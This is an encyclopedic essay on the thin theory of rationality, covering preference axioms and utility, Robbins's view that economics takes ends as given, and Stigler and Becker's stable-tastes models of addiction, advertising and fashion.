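# Thin rationality in economics and decision theory and its neutrality about ends

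## Preferences, utility and what "thin" rationality means

Economists and decision theorists usually call a person rational if her preferences are consistent with one another and her choices serve them, whatever those preferences are for. In this sense, a woman who spends her savings on bottle caps can be as rational as one who gives hers to a hospital, so long as each ranks her options coherently and picks the one she ranks highest. The social theorist Jon Elster called this the thin theory of rationality in *Sour Grapes* (1983). Its critics, who include economists and philosophers, hold that a person can be perfectly consistent and still have unreasonable aims, and that a theory of rationality is incomplete until it covers such cases.

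The disagreement matters in practice in economics because economists use the theory to predict what people will choose and, in policy work, take satisfying people's preferences as the goal. The standard model of a rational agent in artificial intelligence also does not specify the agent's objective.

### Ends, means and preferences

An end is something a person wants for its own sake, and a means is whatever helps to bring an end about. Way's encyclopedia article *Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking. It would be rational for her to stop buying cigarettes and spend less time around other smokers, and irrational to take no steps at all. Giving up smoking is probably not itself an end, since most people do it for their health, but the chain of reasons eventually stops at an end. A means can also be a part or a precondition of an end rather than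 a cause of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the examples of playing one measure of a sonata, which is part of playing the sonata, and registering for a conference, which is a precondition of attending it.

Economists usually discuss ends in terms of preferences. A preference is an agent's ranking of one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains that a preference always belongs to someone and is always comparative, so a man who prefers tea to coffee may dislike both. The options have to include every circumstance that matters to the person ranking them. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, the philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman points out that he has no preference between coffee and beer as such, but ranks coffee with cereal at seven in the morning against beer at the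 same hour, or the two drinks on a hot afternoon after mowing the lawn. Economists let preferences cover everything that influences a choice apart from beliefs and constraints, so the ranking reflects moral scruples and loyalties as well as tastes.

The basic relation is weak preference. Write x ≽ y when a person either prefers x to y or is indifferent between them. She strictly prefers x to y (x ≻ y) when x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not, and she is indifferent (x ~ y) when both hold. Economists then impose two conditions:

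- Completeness: for any two options x and y, either x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both.
- Transitivity: if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.

A ranking that meets both conditions is an ordering. The feasible set contains the options that prices, income, time and other constraints leave open to the chooser. In the simplest model, the chooser knows all the facts. If she is rational, she chooses an option from the feasible set that she ranks at least as high as every other option in it.

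The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay 10 cents for any swap she regards as an improvement. Starting with A, she pays 10 cents to exchange it for C, another 10 to exchange C for B, and another 10 to exchange B for A. She now has her original stamp and is 30 cents poorer, and the dealer can start again. The argument assumes that, however many trades she has already made, there is still some sum small enough for the next swap to be worth it, which she could well reject.

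Transitivity is harder to defend for indifference than for strict preference. Suppose a drinker is offered 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before. She cannot taste the difference one grain makes, so she is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups, yet she may clearly prefer the first cup to the last. Such preferences violate transitivity, but it is hard to see what she has done wrong.

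Completeness is harder to defend as a requirement of reason. Someone may be unable to rank the destruction of the pyramids at Giza against the extinction of the giant panda, and she does not contradict herself by leaving them unranked. Hausman suggests treating completeness as a boundary condition, so that the theory does not apply when people cannot compare their options and therefore cannot choose on the basis of reasons.

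### What a utility function measures

A utility function assigns numbers to options to represent a person's preference ranking, so that u(x) > u(y) exactly when she strictly prefers x to y, and u(x) = u(y) when she is indifferent. Hausman shows how little this involves with the example of Jill, who writes her options on lined paper, with better ones on higher rows and equally good ones on the same row. Completeness guarantees that every option has a place on the page, and transitivity guarantees that no option has to appear on two rows. Jill can number the rows however she likes, as long as higher rows get higher numbers.

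Suppose Jill prefers bread to a banana and a banana to an apple. Here are three ways of numbering her list.

| Option | u | v = u³ | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | 3 | 27 | 10 |
| Banana | 2 | 8 | 9.9 |
| Apple | 1 | 1 | −500 |

All three columns represent the same ranking. If the shop has run out of bread, the feasible set shrinks to the banana and the apple, and the banana has the higher number in each column. In general, if f is any strictly increasing function, then f(u(x)) > f(u(y)) exactly when u(x) > u(y), so f(u) represents the ranking as well as u does.

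Everything else about the numbers is arbitrary. In the first column the banana has twice the utility of the apple, in the second eight times. The step from apple to banana is as large as the step from banana to bread under u, smaller under v and more than five thousand times larger under w. Jill's ranking gives no ground for choosing among these, so none of the numbers can be measuring an amount of pleasure. It would also be a mistake to explain her choice by the banana's greater utility. She picks it because she prefers it, for whatever reason she has, and the number records that she does. (When options are risky, utilities carry more information than this, because the relative sizes of the gaps begin to matter.)

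The word "utility" misleads because it once meant something like pleasure. Jeremy Bentham and some other utilitarians thought of utility as a sensation with an intensity and a duration, and nineteenth-century economists largely agreed that people choose whatever promises the most of it. Vilfredo Pareto argued in 1909 that social scientists should only make comparisons of more and less, since nobody could measure such quantities accurately. Preference then became the basic notion. *Welfare Economics and Social Choice Theory*, a textbook, illustrates the point with a man who will laugh if asked how many units of happiness a banana would give him, but can say whether he would prefer it to an apple.

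Consistent preferences cannot always be represented by a utility function. In Hausman's example, Helen ranks cars by fuel efficiency and looks at acceleration only to break ties, where both qualities vary continuously. Her ranking may be odd, but it is coherent, since it is complete and transitive. Yet no real-valued utility function represents it, because each level of efficiency would need its own interval of numbers, and there are more levels than there are separate intervals on the number line. Economists exclude such rankings by assuming continuity, a further condition they adopt for mathematical convenience.

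### The thin theory

In *Rationality*, the opening chapter of *Sour Grapes*, Elster starts from the idea that a person acts for reasons, which consist of beliefs and desires. The thin theory, a label he adapts from the philosopher John Rawls, leaves those beliefs and desires unexamined except for logical inconsistency. "Consistency, in fact, is what rationality in the thin sense is all about," he writes. He requires it within the person's beliefs, within her desires, and between her action and the beliefs and desires that are her reasons for it.

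The standard illustration is the economist's consumer. In *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy* (1991), the economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin says that the feasible set corresponds roughly to the consumer's beliefs, which the model assumes to be correct, and the preference ordering to her desires. The action is her purchase of the best feasible basket of goods. Mongin also warns against identifying thin rationality with choosing the best option. Suppose someone strictly prefers x to y and y to z but is indifferent between x and z. Her preferences violate transitivity, but every set of these options still has a best member, such as x when all three are available. She can therefore choose optimally without being fully consistent. Elster also allows a weaker version of the theory, in which an action need only be one way of satisfying the desire, so a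 consistent person need not choose the best option. Herbert Simon's satisficer, who settles for an option that is good enough, can meet that standard.

A stark example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows what the thin theory permits. A madman wants above all to set off a nuclear war. He knows that pressing a certain button, and nothing else, will do it, and he intends to press it. He is thinly rational because his beliefs are true, his desires do not conflict, and his intention fits both.

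The thin theory would count him as irrational only if the story were different. He might believe both that the button is live and that someone has disconnected it. He might prefer war to an armed truce, an armed truce to disarmament, and disarmament to war. Or he might want war more than anything, intend to bring it about, and believe that pressing the button is the only way to do so, yet refuse to form an intention to press it. He could repair this last failure either by pressing the button or by giving up the war, and consistency alone does not favour either.

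That is why a judgment of thin rationality is not advice. Way notes that ends whose means would be wicked or crazy cast doubt on the natural thought that anyone with an end ought to take the means to it. Philosophers therefore often separate what would make a person's attitudes cohere from what that person has reason to do. The madman ought to press the button if his reasons all come from his own strongest desires, but if they come from what is valuable independently of anyone's desires, presumably he ought not to, and his coherence does not excuse him.

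The thin theory places as few demands on beliefs as on desires. Someone who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes petrol for gin acts coherently when he drinks the petrol, whether he had good evidence that it was gin or only a hunch. Elster thinks this standard is too weak and develops a broad theory, under which the beliefs and desires behind an action must also be rational.

Still, the thin theory gives more grounds for criticism than the example of the madman suggests, because people want much of what they want as a means to something else. Hausman imagines Peter, who would rather have a side serving of mouse droppings than one of carrots. The thin theory allows this preference on its own. But if Peter also prefers being healthy to being ill, and knows what mouse droppings do to people, his preferences are inconsistent, and a critic can tell him so without judging his ends. Most everyday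 complaints about foolish choices are probably of this kind. Critics of the thin theory disagree with it about cases where a person's strange or cruel preference is consistent with everything else he wants and believes.

### Selfishness, consistency and neutrality

People who discuss "economic man" often conflate three logically independent claims: that people are selfish, that they are consistent, and that nobody can criticise their ends.

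Selfishness concerns the content of preferences. Francis Edgeworth wrote in 1881 that the first principle of economics is that every agent acts only from self-interest, and Sen opens *Rational Fools* (1977), his attack on the economists' picture of man, with that line. Other economists reject the principle outright. In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life* (1992), Becker assumes that people maximise welfare as they conceive it, whether they are "selfish, altruistic, loyal, spiteful, or masochistic". His work on discrimination depends on this assumption. He observes that some employees refuse to work under a woman or a black manager even when the job pays well. Becker treats the prejudice for which they give up money as one of their preferences, and analyses their behaviour like anyone else's. The same model fits a mother who consistently puts her children before herself.

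The confusion persists partly because "maximising one's own utility" sounds like looking after oneself. If whatever a person chooses counts as what she prefers, and whatever she prefers counts as serving her utility, then she pursues her own utility in everything she does, including dying for a stranger. Amartya Sen calls this definitional egoism and observes that it involves nothing beyond internal consistency. The first step comes from Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices so as to avoid appealing to mental states. This step is doubtful even in simple cases. In Hausman's counterexample, Romeo poisons himself because he believes Juliet is dead, when in fact he could still elope with her, so he chooses death without preferring it to eloping.

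Consistency concerns the form of preferences. Economists claim both that people's preferences are consistent and that they should be. In experiments, psychologists and behavioural economists have found systematic violations of the axioms, which are evidence against the first claim. The violations are much weaker evidence against the second, just as people's mistakes in arithmetic don't cast doubt on its rules.

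Neutrality about ends is a further claim that does not follow from either of the others. Someone can believe that a rational person must be consistent and also that cruelty for its own sake is unreasonable. Economists who decline to criticise ends may only be describing a division of labour. A reviewer of Sen's work in The New York Review of Books reports the common view that the ends people pursue, and how they came to have them, are not "any of the economist's business". Someone can accept that and still think that questions about ends have answers, which philosophers or the people concerned should look for.

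The more ambitious form of neutrality is a claim about reason itself. It goes back to David Hume, who argued in the eighteenth century that reason serves the passions and cannot oppose them by itself. Philosophers now use "Humean" for the thesis that practical rationality consists only of choosing suitable means to one's ends. On this view, a person makes no rational mistake in ignoring morality if it does not serve her ends. Max Weber, writing in the early twentieth century, took a broader view of rational action. He distinguished instrumentally rational action, which a person chooses for its expected results, from value-rational action, which she performs because she believes in its worth whatever the results.

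## Robbins and the definition of economics that takes ends as given

Lionel Robbins, a professor at the London School of Economics, gave the best-known statement of economists' neutrality about ends in *An Essay on the Nature & Significance of Economic Science* (1932, revised 1935). He argued that economists had misdescribed their subject as the study of the causes of material welfare, when their theories applied to any choice about how to use limited resources. On a correct definition, he thought, economists have no reason to rank the purposes for which people use those resources.

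### The material-welfare definition

The definition Robbins attacked came from *Wealth*, a textbook by his teacher, Edwin Cannan. Robbins tested it against the theory of wages. A sewage collector's work contributes to material welfare and an orchestral player's does not, yet the same theory explains what both earn. Either may spend the money on bread or a seat at the theatre. Cannan had also called the political economy of war a contradiction in terms, because war does not cause material welfare. Robbins pointed out that Cannan said this in a book that used economic analysis throughout to explain the problems of a country at war.

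Robbins's doubts began with war economics. Howson (2004), in *The Origins of Lionel Robbins's Essay on the Nature and Significance*, quotes his recollection of lecturing on the subject to army officers soon after he joined the School's staff. He found that he was relying on the analysis Cannan had taught him, although Cannan's definition of economics excluded the subject. In his notes for an introductory course in 1926–27, he still told students that material well-being would do as a first approximation. He later wrote "No No" in the margin, and by the end of 1928 he had his own definition.

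Robbins's most damaging objection to Cannan's definition concerns time. Cannan could call Robinson Crusoe's potato digging economic and his conversations with his parrot non-economic, because only the digging pursues material welfare. But Crusoe has only twenty-four hours in a day and must decide how many to give to each activity. That decision seems clearly economic, yet Cannan's definition covers only one of the two activities.

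### Scarce means and neutral economists

Robbins built his replacement definition on a similar case, an isolated man dividing his time between producing income and enjoying leisure. The man has to economise because he wants both, cannot have all he wants of both, can use his time for either, and finds one more important than the other. If any of these four conditions fails, Robbins thought, the economic problem disappears. Someone with ample time and money for everything she wants does not have to give anything up. Manna that nobody could trade or store may have been scarce, but people had no use for it other than eating it.

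The condition about importance appears only in the second edition. Robbins added it because he thought a person with two equally important ends and the means for only one would be stuck, like the ass in the fable between two bundles of hay. Modern theorists would let an indifferent chooser take either bundle, so they do not need the condition in this form. But the condition does show that Robbins takes a ranking of ends as given, not just a list.

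He therefore defined economics as the science that examines "human behaviour as a relationship between ends and scarce means which have alternative uses". The definition picks out an aspect of behaviour, not a kind of behaviour. Growing potatoes and writing philosophy each have an economic aspect if they use time that the person could have spent on something else she wants. The definition also separates economics from engineering. Robbins says that if Crusoe wants his limited stock of wood only for a fire, he needs to know only how to make fires. If he also wants a fence, he can't decide how to divide the wood from his skill in carpentry and fire-making alone, because the decision depends on how much he values warmth and protection.

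Neutrality follows fairly directly from this. A choice has an economic aspect because ends compete for scarce means, and they compete in the same way whether they are noble or base. To explain the choice, an economist therefore needs to know what the ends are and how the chooser ranks them, but not whether they are worth having. Robbins illustrates this with a community of sybarites, devoted to gross and sensual pleasures, who are converted to asceticism by a Savonarola, a preacher like the friar who denounced luxury in Renaissance Florence. The rent of vineyards falls and the rent of quarries that supply stone for churches rises. Demand has changed, but an economist can analyse the division of time between prayer and good works with the same concepts she used for its division between orgies and sleep.

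Robbins applied this neutrality to trades that others excluded from economics. Cannan had said that nobody regards sexual services or the sale of indulgences as economic goods. Robbins replied that an economist may think prostitution does no good in any ethical sense and still explain its price as she would explain the price of "hired rhetoric". He was equally critical of economists who tried to make admirable ends look profitable. Sir Josiah Stamp, who wanted to save a sixteenth-century house in Birmingham from railway sidings, had argued that attention to beauty increases material welfare in the long run. Robbins sympathised with the aim but thought the argument wishful, because people sometimes have to choose between beauty and material welfare.

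The definition also limits what an economist may call uneconomical. The word properly applies to using more scarce means than an end requires, never to the end itself. In the first edition, Robbins gives the example of a minimum wage above the market level, which he believed would certainly cause unemployment and destroy capital. If the people who impose it know this and still think avoiding very low wages is worth these effects, he says, economists cannot call their policy uneconomical. Robbins had a low opinion of such preferences, but he presented it as a private one.

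All this supports neutrality about ends only as a division of labour. Robbins's further arguments for separating economics from ethics are contested. Mongin (2008), in *Robbins and the Separation of Ethics and Economics*, holds that they have essentially nothing to do with so strong a conclusion.

### Choosing with knowledge

Critics often complained that economists assume people are rational. In the second edition, Robbins replied that "rational" has several meanings. Economists do not assume that people are rational in the sense of acting in ethically appropriate ways. When describing a market in perfect equilibrium, they do assume that people are consistent, but Robbins regarded this as a simplification, like assuming perfect foresight. Comparing everything one might buy takes time and attention, so a sensible person may prefer to tolerate some inconsistency. The only kind of rationality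 economists must assume is purposiveness, because people without aims would not be using means to achieve them.

Robbins uses a more demanding notion of rationality in chapter VI, where he asks what economics is good for. He describes rational choice as "choice with complete awareness of the alternatives rejected". Citizens might vote for a tariff to protect farming because they want a secure food supply in wartime or an unspoilt countryside. Robbins sees nothing irrational in that if they know what they will lose as consumers. He thought most voters notice only that the tariff helps farmers, and that economists can tell them about its other effects. He says the same of people who value equality of incomes above everything else. Their preference is not uneconomic, but they hold it rationally only if they understand what an equal society would require them to sacrifice.

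Robbins's standard requires more of people's beliefs than the thin theory does. By that standard, the man who mistakes petrol for gin does not choose rationally, since he does not know what he is choosing. No one has complete awareness, and Robbins may have recognized this, because where the first edition says that we must know what we prefer in order "to be rational", the second says "to be completely rational". Neither edition places any further requirement on the ends.

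Robbins also claims that economics helps people choose ends that are consistent with each other. In a footnote he explains that he means consistency of achievement, not consistency of ends. Economists have nothing to say about whether it is ethically inconsistent to serve two masters, but they can detect conflicts such as the impossibility of being with both masters at once when they are in different places. His main example is that a government cannot keep both its prices and its exchange rates stable when conditions change at different rates in different countries.

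In this example, a finance minister who wants both kinds of stability does not contradict herself. She can have a complete and transitive ranking that puts both above either one, and either one above neither. Her mistake is to think the feasible set includes a policy that delivers both. An economist corrects her view of the feasible set and leaves the ranking to her. Laera (2025), in *Value neutrality and the question of ends in teleological economic definitions*, says that Robbins's approach excludes the investigation of incompatible ends, but Robbins investigates them in this passage. Robbins excludes a verdict on which end the minister should give up.

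Robbins thought that much political trouble came from such conflicts, often within the same people, who want low prices as consumers and security as producers. If their work is to have any practical point, economists must assume that it would be desirable for such people to act rationally, though not that they actually do. He concluded that economics depends "if not for its existence, at least for its significance, on an ultimate valuation", namely that rationality and the ability to choose with knowledge are desirable. Someone who prefers to surrender to every impulse has no use for economics, and Robbins said that no argument with such a person is possible.

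This admission is consistent with the neutrality he claimed earlier. A theory of prices can be true of impulsive people as well as reflective ones, and the valuation explains only why anyone should consult the theory before acting. But it means that Robbins was not neutral about every end. He described the revolt against reason as a revolt against life itself, which treats it as more than a difference in taste.

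### Sources and reception

In his preface Robbins acknowledged a special debt to the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises and to Philip Wicksteed, whose *Common Sense of Political Economy* (1910) analysed everyday choices and market purchases in the same way. How much he owed to each is disputed. Scarantino's *On the Role of Values in Economic Science* reports a claim that the definition repeats, almost word for word, one that the Austrian Hans Mayer published in 1922. Howson shows from Robbins's lecture notes that he added the Austrian references late, mainly to bring in recent literature, and she cites his biographer Denis O'Brien's judgment that Wicksteed was his primary source. But the late references are weak evidence that he read the Austrians late, and Robbins recalled studying both them and Wicksteed while he was working out the definition.

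The case for neutrality came chiefly from Max Weber, who held that a social scientist can treat people's valuations as facts that help explain what they do, without sharing or rejecting them. Robbins's example is pork. Asking or watching people can show how much pork they will buy at each price, but it cannot show that valuing pork is wrong. The belief that it is wrong still belongs in the explanation because it affects what people buy. When R. W. Souter attacked this attitude as positivism, Robbins answered that Souter would have to demolish Weber first.

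Scarantino finds that early reactions to Robbins's book in the journals were largely negative, although Robbins said that he was only setting out what most modern economists already believed. Scarantino argues that many critics had understood the book but disagreed that economists could or should keep values out of their science. Some younger economists did move towards Robbins's position. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, who had both belonged to his circle at the London School of Economics, launched a "new welfare economics" that avoided comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. Robbins had argued that such comparisons rest on convention and that no observation can test them.

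The historians of economics Roger Backhouse and Steven Medema found in *Defining Economics* (2009) that Robbins's definition took around three decades to gain acceptance, and that significant dissent remained even then. In Singh's interview *Roger Backhouse On Robbins, Keynes, Samuelson*, Backhouse says that economists writing in journals increasingly embraced it in the 1960s, when other social scientists were taking up rational choice, though he thinks it hard to say which development caused which. Laera lists several widely used textbooks that still build on it, including those by Gregory Mankiw and by Paul Krugman and Robin Wells. Economists have never used it exclusively, though. Backhouse and Medema's *Retrospectives* (2009) surveys contemporary textbooks and finds economics also described as the study of the economy, of coordination and of human behaviour.

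Part of Robbins's message was lost as his definition spread. Colander argues in *What Was "It" that Robbins Was Defining?* that Robbins wanted value judgments kept out of economic science but thought them indispensable in political economy, the branch that deals with policy. The second edition supports this reading. In it, Robbins complains that critics had misread him as telling economists to keep quiet about public affairs, and he remarks that an economist who is only an economist, and no genius at it, is "a pretty poor fish".

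### Objections to treating ends as given

The American economist Frank Knight had already argued in the 1920s that people's wants change as they act on them, and that people often care less about satisfying the wants they have than about acquiring better ones. Someone who attends concerts she does not yet enjoy, hoping to learn to enjoy them, is trying to change her own ranking. An economist who takes that ranking as given leaves out much of what she is doing. Laera makes the related point that Robbins's definition assumes the means people use do not alter the end.

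Robbins has a good reply to part of this. Economists who take ends as given do not explain them, but they can allow the ends to change. The sybarites' ends change completely, and the analysis continues with new demands. An economist can also count the wish for better taste as one more end, which competes with others for the concertgoer's evenings and money. That works if she has a settled view of which tastes are better, but less well if she is still making up her mind, because there is not yet a ranking to take as given. Economists also cannot use the analysis to judge whether the sybarites' conversion was an improvement. It presumably left them much worse off by their old ranking and much better off by their new one, and Robbins offers no third standpoint from which an economist could compare the two.

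The sociologist Talcott Parsons objected in a 1934 article on the *Essay* that ends are not facts like a stock of timber. An end is a future state of affairs that someone is trying to bring about, so an observer cannot see it directly in present behaviour. He also thought that ends form systems. A person can weigh one aim against another only if the two are connected, and members of a society hold many of their ultimate aims in common. A theory that treats each person's ends as separate data therefore leaves out the shared aims that make orderly dealings between people possible.

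In the second edition, Robbins largely agrees with Parsons about the nature of ends. In 1932 he had written of "stimuli to behaviour" and of valuing things in a "behaviouristic sense". In 1935 he removed both phrases and insisted that nobody can define an end in terms of external behaviour alone. On the connections among ends, he could answer that a ranking already relates a person's aims to one another, and that explaining where shared values come from is a job for sociologists. Parsons wanted sociologists to have that job, so the two men could have agreed on a division of labour. But economists may not be able to leave the study of values entirely to sociologists. Savonarola's converts might also refuse to lend at interest or to enforce old debts, and an economist who assumed that only their demand for wine and masonry had changed would then predict badly. To predict well, she would need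 to understand their new faith, though she would not have to approve or disapprove of it.

A more recent objection comes from the economist Amos Witztum, co-editor of *Lionel Robbins's essay on the nature and significance of economic science* (2009), a volume of anniversary papers. He argues that economists who ignore ends are not neutral, because they tacitly adopt the end of having as much of the means as possible. If an economist may not ask what resources are for, she can only recommend having more of them. Yet more is not better for every purpose. An ascetic community might regard growing wealth as a threat, and other people might care more about how they work or how they share what they produce than about how much they produce.

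Robbins's own examples are the best reply to Witztum's charge. He refuses to condemn the minimum wage even though he expects it to reduce output, and he accepts a wheat tariff that makes consumers poorer if it serves national defence. He judges economy by whether people could achieve their ends with less sacrifice, and those ends can include leisure, equality or a simple life. On this test, saving resources matters only because people value other uses for them. The charge is therefore stronger against economists who treat a larger national income as an improvement in itself than against Robbins, who warned that such totals rest on conventional assumptions.

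Even so, Robbins's own writing lends this criticism some support. In 1932 he had said that economists need not decide whether all conduct has a single ultimate end. In a footnote to the second edition he wrote that his account was compatible with there being one such end, "the maximising of satisfaction, 'utility', or what not", and that the ends he discussed were steps towards it. Read literally, the footnote treats the ascetic's prayers and the sybarite's dinners as means to the same ultimate end, one that economists have chosen for everyone. His argument does not need the footnote, since a ranking of ends is enough for every example in the book.

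## Stigler and Becker on stable and uniform tastes

Robbins took people's ends as given, but he let them differ from person to person and change over time, as the sybarites' did. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker 1977) proposed that economists explain behaviour without appealing to such differences and changes. An economist who followed this advice would look for something that had made prayer cheaper or feasting more expensive for Savonarola's converts, rather than say that they had acquired new tastes.

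### Two readings of the proverb

"De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum," the title of Stigler and Becker's 1977 paper, means that there is no disputing about tastes. On the usual reading, argument has to stop at a difference in taste. A critic can tell an arsonist that his methods are inefficient but cannot reason him out of wanting to set fires, so others can only deter or punish him. Stigler and Becker preferred another reading, on which people don't argue about tastes, just as they don't argue about the Rocky Mountains, because both will still be there next year and are the same for everyone.

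Only the usual reading concerns the criticism of ends, while the Rocky Mountains reading concerns what explains behaviour. If people in one town drink far more coffee than people in the next, an economist who accepts the usual reading can put this down to taste and leave the rest to psychologists or anthropologists. An economist who accepts the Rocky Mountains reading has to keep looking for a difference in prices or incomes, however well hidden. Stigler and Becker wanted economists to choose between the two approaches by their "comparative analytical productivities", that is, by which gives more useful results.

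Stigler and Becker assumed that tastes are stable and uniform in order to explain what people do. This assumption does not imply that ends are beyond criticism. If everyone had the same fixed taste for cruelty, that taste could not explain why one person behaved differently from another, but people could still have good reason to condemn it.

The postulate covers all widespread or persistent behaviour, and Stigler and Becker conceded that they could not prove it directly. They listed puzzles they could not solve, such as why so few modern societies have polygynous families, and expected that anyone who heard the answers would quickly raise a dozen more puzzles. They supported the postulate with examples of behaviour that economists usually explained by changing tastes but could, they thought, explain better without them.

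### Household production

The postulate looks false at first sight, since some people love opera and others cannot sit through it. Stigler and Becker answered that opera tickets are not what people ultimately want. In their model, a household buys market goods and combines them with its own time and skill to produce "commodities", such as meals, health or the appreciation of music. Its utility depends only on the commodities:

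U = U(Z₁, …, Zₘ), where each Zᵢ = fᵢ(goods, time, skill, other inputs)

Commodities have a shadow price rather than a market price, because nobody sells them. The shadow price is what it costs the household to produce one more unit, including the value of its time. Suppose a home-cooked dinner takes $8 of ingredients and an hour's work. It costs $23 for someone who could earn $15 in that hour, and $68 for someone who could earn $60. If both could have an equally good dinner delivered for $50, the first would cook and the second would order in. The two differ only in their wages, though a neighbour might conclude that the second person dislikes cooking.

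The function U stays the same across people and over time. All the differences come from wages, prices, incomes and the production functions fᵢ, which depend on each person's skills.

### Music and heroin

The economist Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker explained this without any change in taste. A beginner who could earn $20 an hour, and who needs two hours of listening to produce one unit of music appreciation, forgoes $40 in earnings for each unit. If practice halves the time she needs, a unit costs her only $20. Music appreciation has become cheaper relative to everything else she might produce, so she consumes more of it, although her utility function has not changed.

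Practice now will save her time later, which also gives her a reason to start. The shadow price of a unit of appreciation is w/MP − A, where w is the wage, MP is the appreciation that an extra hour produces, and A is the present value of the time saved later. For the beginner, w/MP is $20 divided by one half, or $40. If a unit of appreciation now will save her half an hour in future, A is $10 before discounting and the shadow price is $30. A shrinks towards zero as she gets older, because she has fewer years left to use the skill. Stigler and Becker therefore expected the habit of music to grow more strongly in the young.

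Stigler and Becker can therefore answer the case of the concertgoer who attends concerts she does not yet enjoy, which seemed to fit Knight's view of changing wants so well. They can say that she has wanted music appreciation all along and is learning to produce it more efficiently, not trying to change her ranking. Like the reply available to Robbins, this assumes that she has already decided that music is worth the trouble. Emmett (2006) wrote a reply to Stigler and Becker in imitation of Knight, *De gustibus est disputandum*, whose title means that tastes are open to dispute.

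With heroin, past consumption has the opposite effect. The commodity is euphoria, and each use leaves the user less able to produce it later. Suppose a $20 dose at first yields one unit of euphoria, but a habituated user needs two doses for the same amount. The table compares the habituated user with the listener, using invented quantities.

| | Shadow price per unit (ignoring later effects) | Units consumed | Time or doses used |
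|---|---|---|---|
| Music, beginner | $40 | 3 | 6 hours |
| Music, practised | $20 | 8 | 8 hours |
| Heroin, new user | $20 | 6 | 6 doses |
| Heroin, habituated | $40 | 4 | 8 doses |

Both the listener and the user put in more than before, though she gets more music and he gets less euphoria. Her hours rise because her demand is elastic, meaning that her consumption increases more than proportionally when the price falls. If she had increased her consumption from three units to only five, her listening time would have fallen from six hours to five. His doses rise because his demand is inelastic. If he had cut back to two units of euphoria, he would have needed only four doses. Stigler and Becker concluded that inelastic demand causes heroin addiction, whereas people commonly suppose that addiction makes demand inelastic.

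Stigler and Becker called heroin addiction harmful only in the sense that past use makes the user less efficient at producing euphoria. They added that stopping someone who foresaw all the consequences and took heroin anyway would lower his utility. This follows because his own utility function is the model's only standard for judging his choice. Someone who thinks euphoria is not worth a ruined life disagrees with him about ends, and the model does not address that disagreement.

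### Custom, advertising and fashion

Stigler and Becker treated custom as a way of saving on the cost of making decisions, whereas economists had often treated it as an alternative to calculation. Suppose a shopper buys something for $10 each week, searching for the best price takes $4 worth of her time, and the price at the shop she picks rises by 5% with each purchase. In their model, the best number of purchases between searches is about √(2C/dp), where C is the cost of a search, d is the rate at which the price rises, and p is the price. Here that is √(8/0.5), or 4. She returns to the same shop out of habit three times out of four, and she would be worse off if she searched every week.

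Stigler and Becker explained the conservatism of the old in a similar way. When a country modernises, an older farmer has more knowledge to replace than a younger one and fewer years to benefit from what he learns, so he changes less, even if the two have the same tastes.

John Kenneth Galbraith held that the main function of advertising is to create desires. Stigler and Becker replied that advertising changes what consumers believe they will get from a product. If a $10 bottle of scent seems to provide a quarter more prestige after a campaign, the amount of prestige that used to cost $10 now costs $8, and people buy more. Their account also predicts that firms in perfectly competitive markets can have a reason to advertise, contrary to the textbook view. A jeweller has such a reason because it competes with furriers and car makers to supply prestige, and the incentive may be greater the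 stiffer the competition.

Stigler and Becker acknowledged that the consumer's belief can be false, so their claim that advertising leaves tastes unchanged does not defend advertising. A critic who accepts the claim can still object that advertising creates mistaken beliefs, though not that it corrupts desires. The thin theory does not examine those beliefs either, unless they are inconsistent.

Stigler and Becker suggested that people follow fashion to gain social distinction, a commodity they always want. This would reconcile stable tastes with fashion, which seems the hardest case for them. A new coat provides distinction only while few others have one. When other people dress better, a person's standing falls unless she spends more herself, so she may feel forced to follow a fashion she never liked. This explanation predicts that fashion gets more attention in rich countries than in poor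 ones, even if tastes are the same. It also fits the fact that fashions are common in clothes, which are visible and wear out, but unknown in pistons.

### Rational addiction and its tests

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, turned the treatment of heroin into a full theory. A person in their model is rational if she follows a consistent plan to maximise utility over time. She has a stock of past consumption, which affects both what she enjoys now and what she can earn. She is potentially addicted to a good if consuming more of it now leads her to consume more later. Near a steady level of consumption, this happens when

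(σ + 2δ)a > b

where σ is the rate at which she discounts the future, δ is the rate at which the effects of past use wear off, a is the amount by which past use raises the value of using more now, and b is the rate at which the marginal harm of past use grows. Take two people with δ = 0.1, a = 1 and b = 0.3. If the first discounts the future at 5%, the left side is 0.25 and she is not at risk. If the second discounts it at 15%, the left side is 0.35 and he is.

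When the effect is strong enough, consumption dwindles to nothing below a threshold and climbs to a high level above it. Becker and Murphy used this to explain why strong addictions end abruptly and why temporary stress can have permanent effects. Two men with the same utility function, wealth and prices may end up differently if one was sent to fight in Vietnam and crossed the threshold there. Critics objected that real addicts are miserable. Becker and Murphy answered that misery often leads people into addiction, and that addicts would be more miserable if someone kept the drug from them.

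Stigler and Becker had written that they knew of no significant behaviour that impatience helped to explain, and that applying stable preferences consistently implies no discounting of the future. Becker and Murphy's theory departs from the 1977 postulate by letting people differ in impatience and using those differences to explain behaviour. For example, they suggested that educated people smoke less partly because they care more about the future. That is a difference in taste, unless something else accounts for the difference in impatience.

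The main testable prediction is that smokers who expect cigarettes to become more expensive will cut down now, because smoking today is worth less to someone who will smoke less tomorrow. Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, found this pattern in data on American states from 1955 to 1985. They also found that consumption responds almost twice as much to price in the long run as in the short run. Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, tested the model on individual smokers and found that younger and less educated people behaved much more myopically than others.

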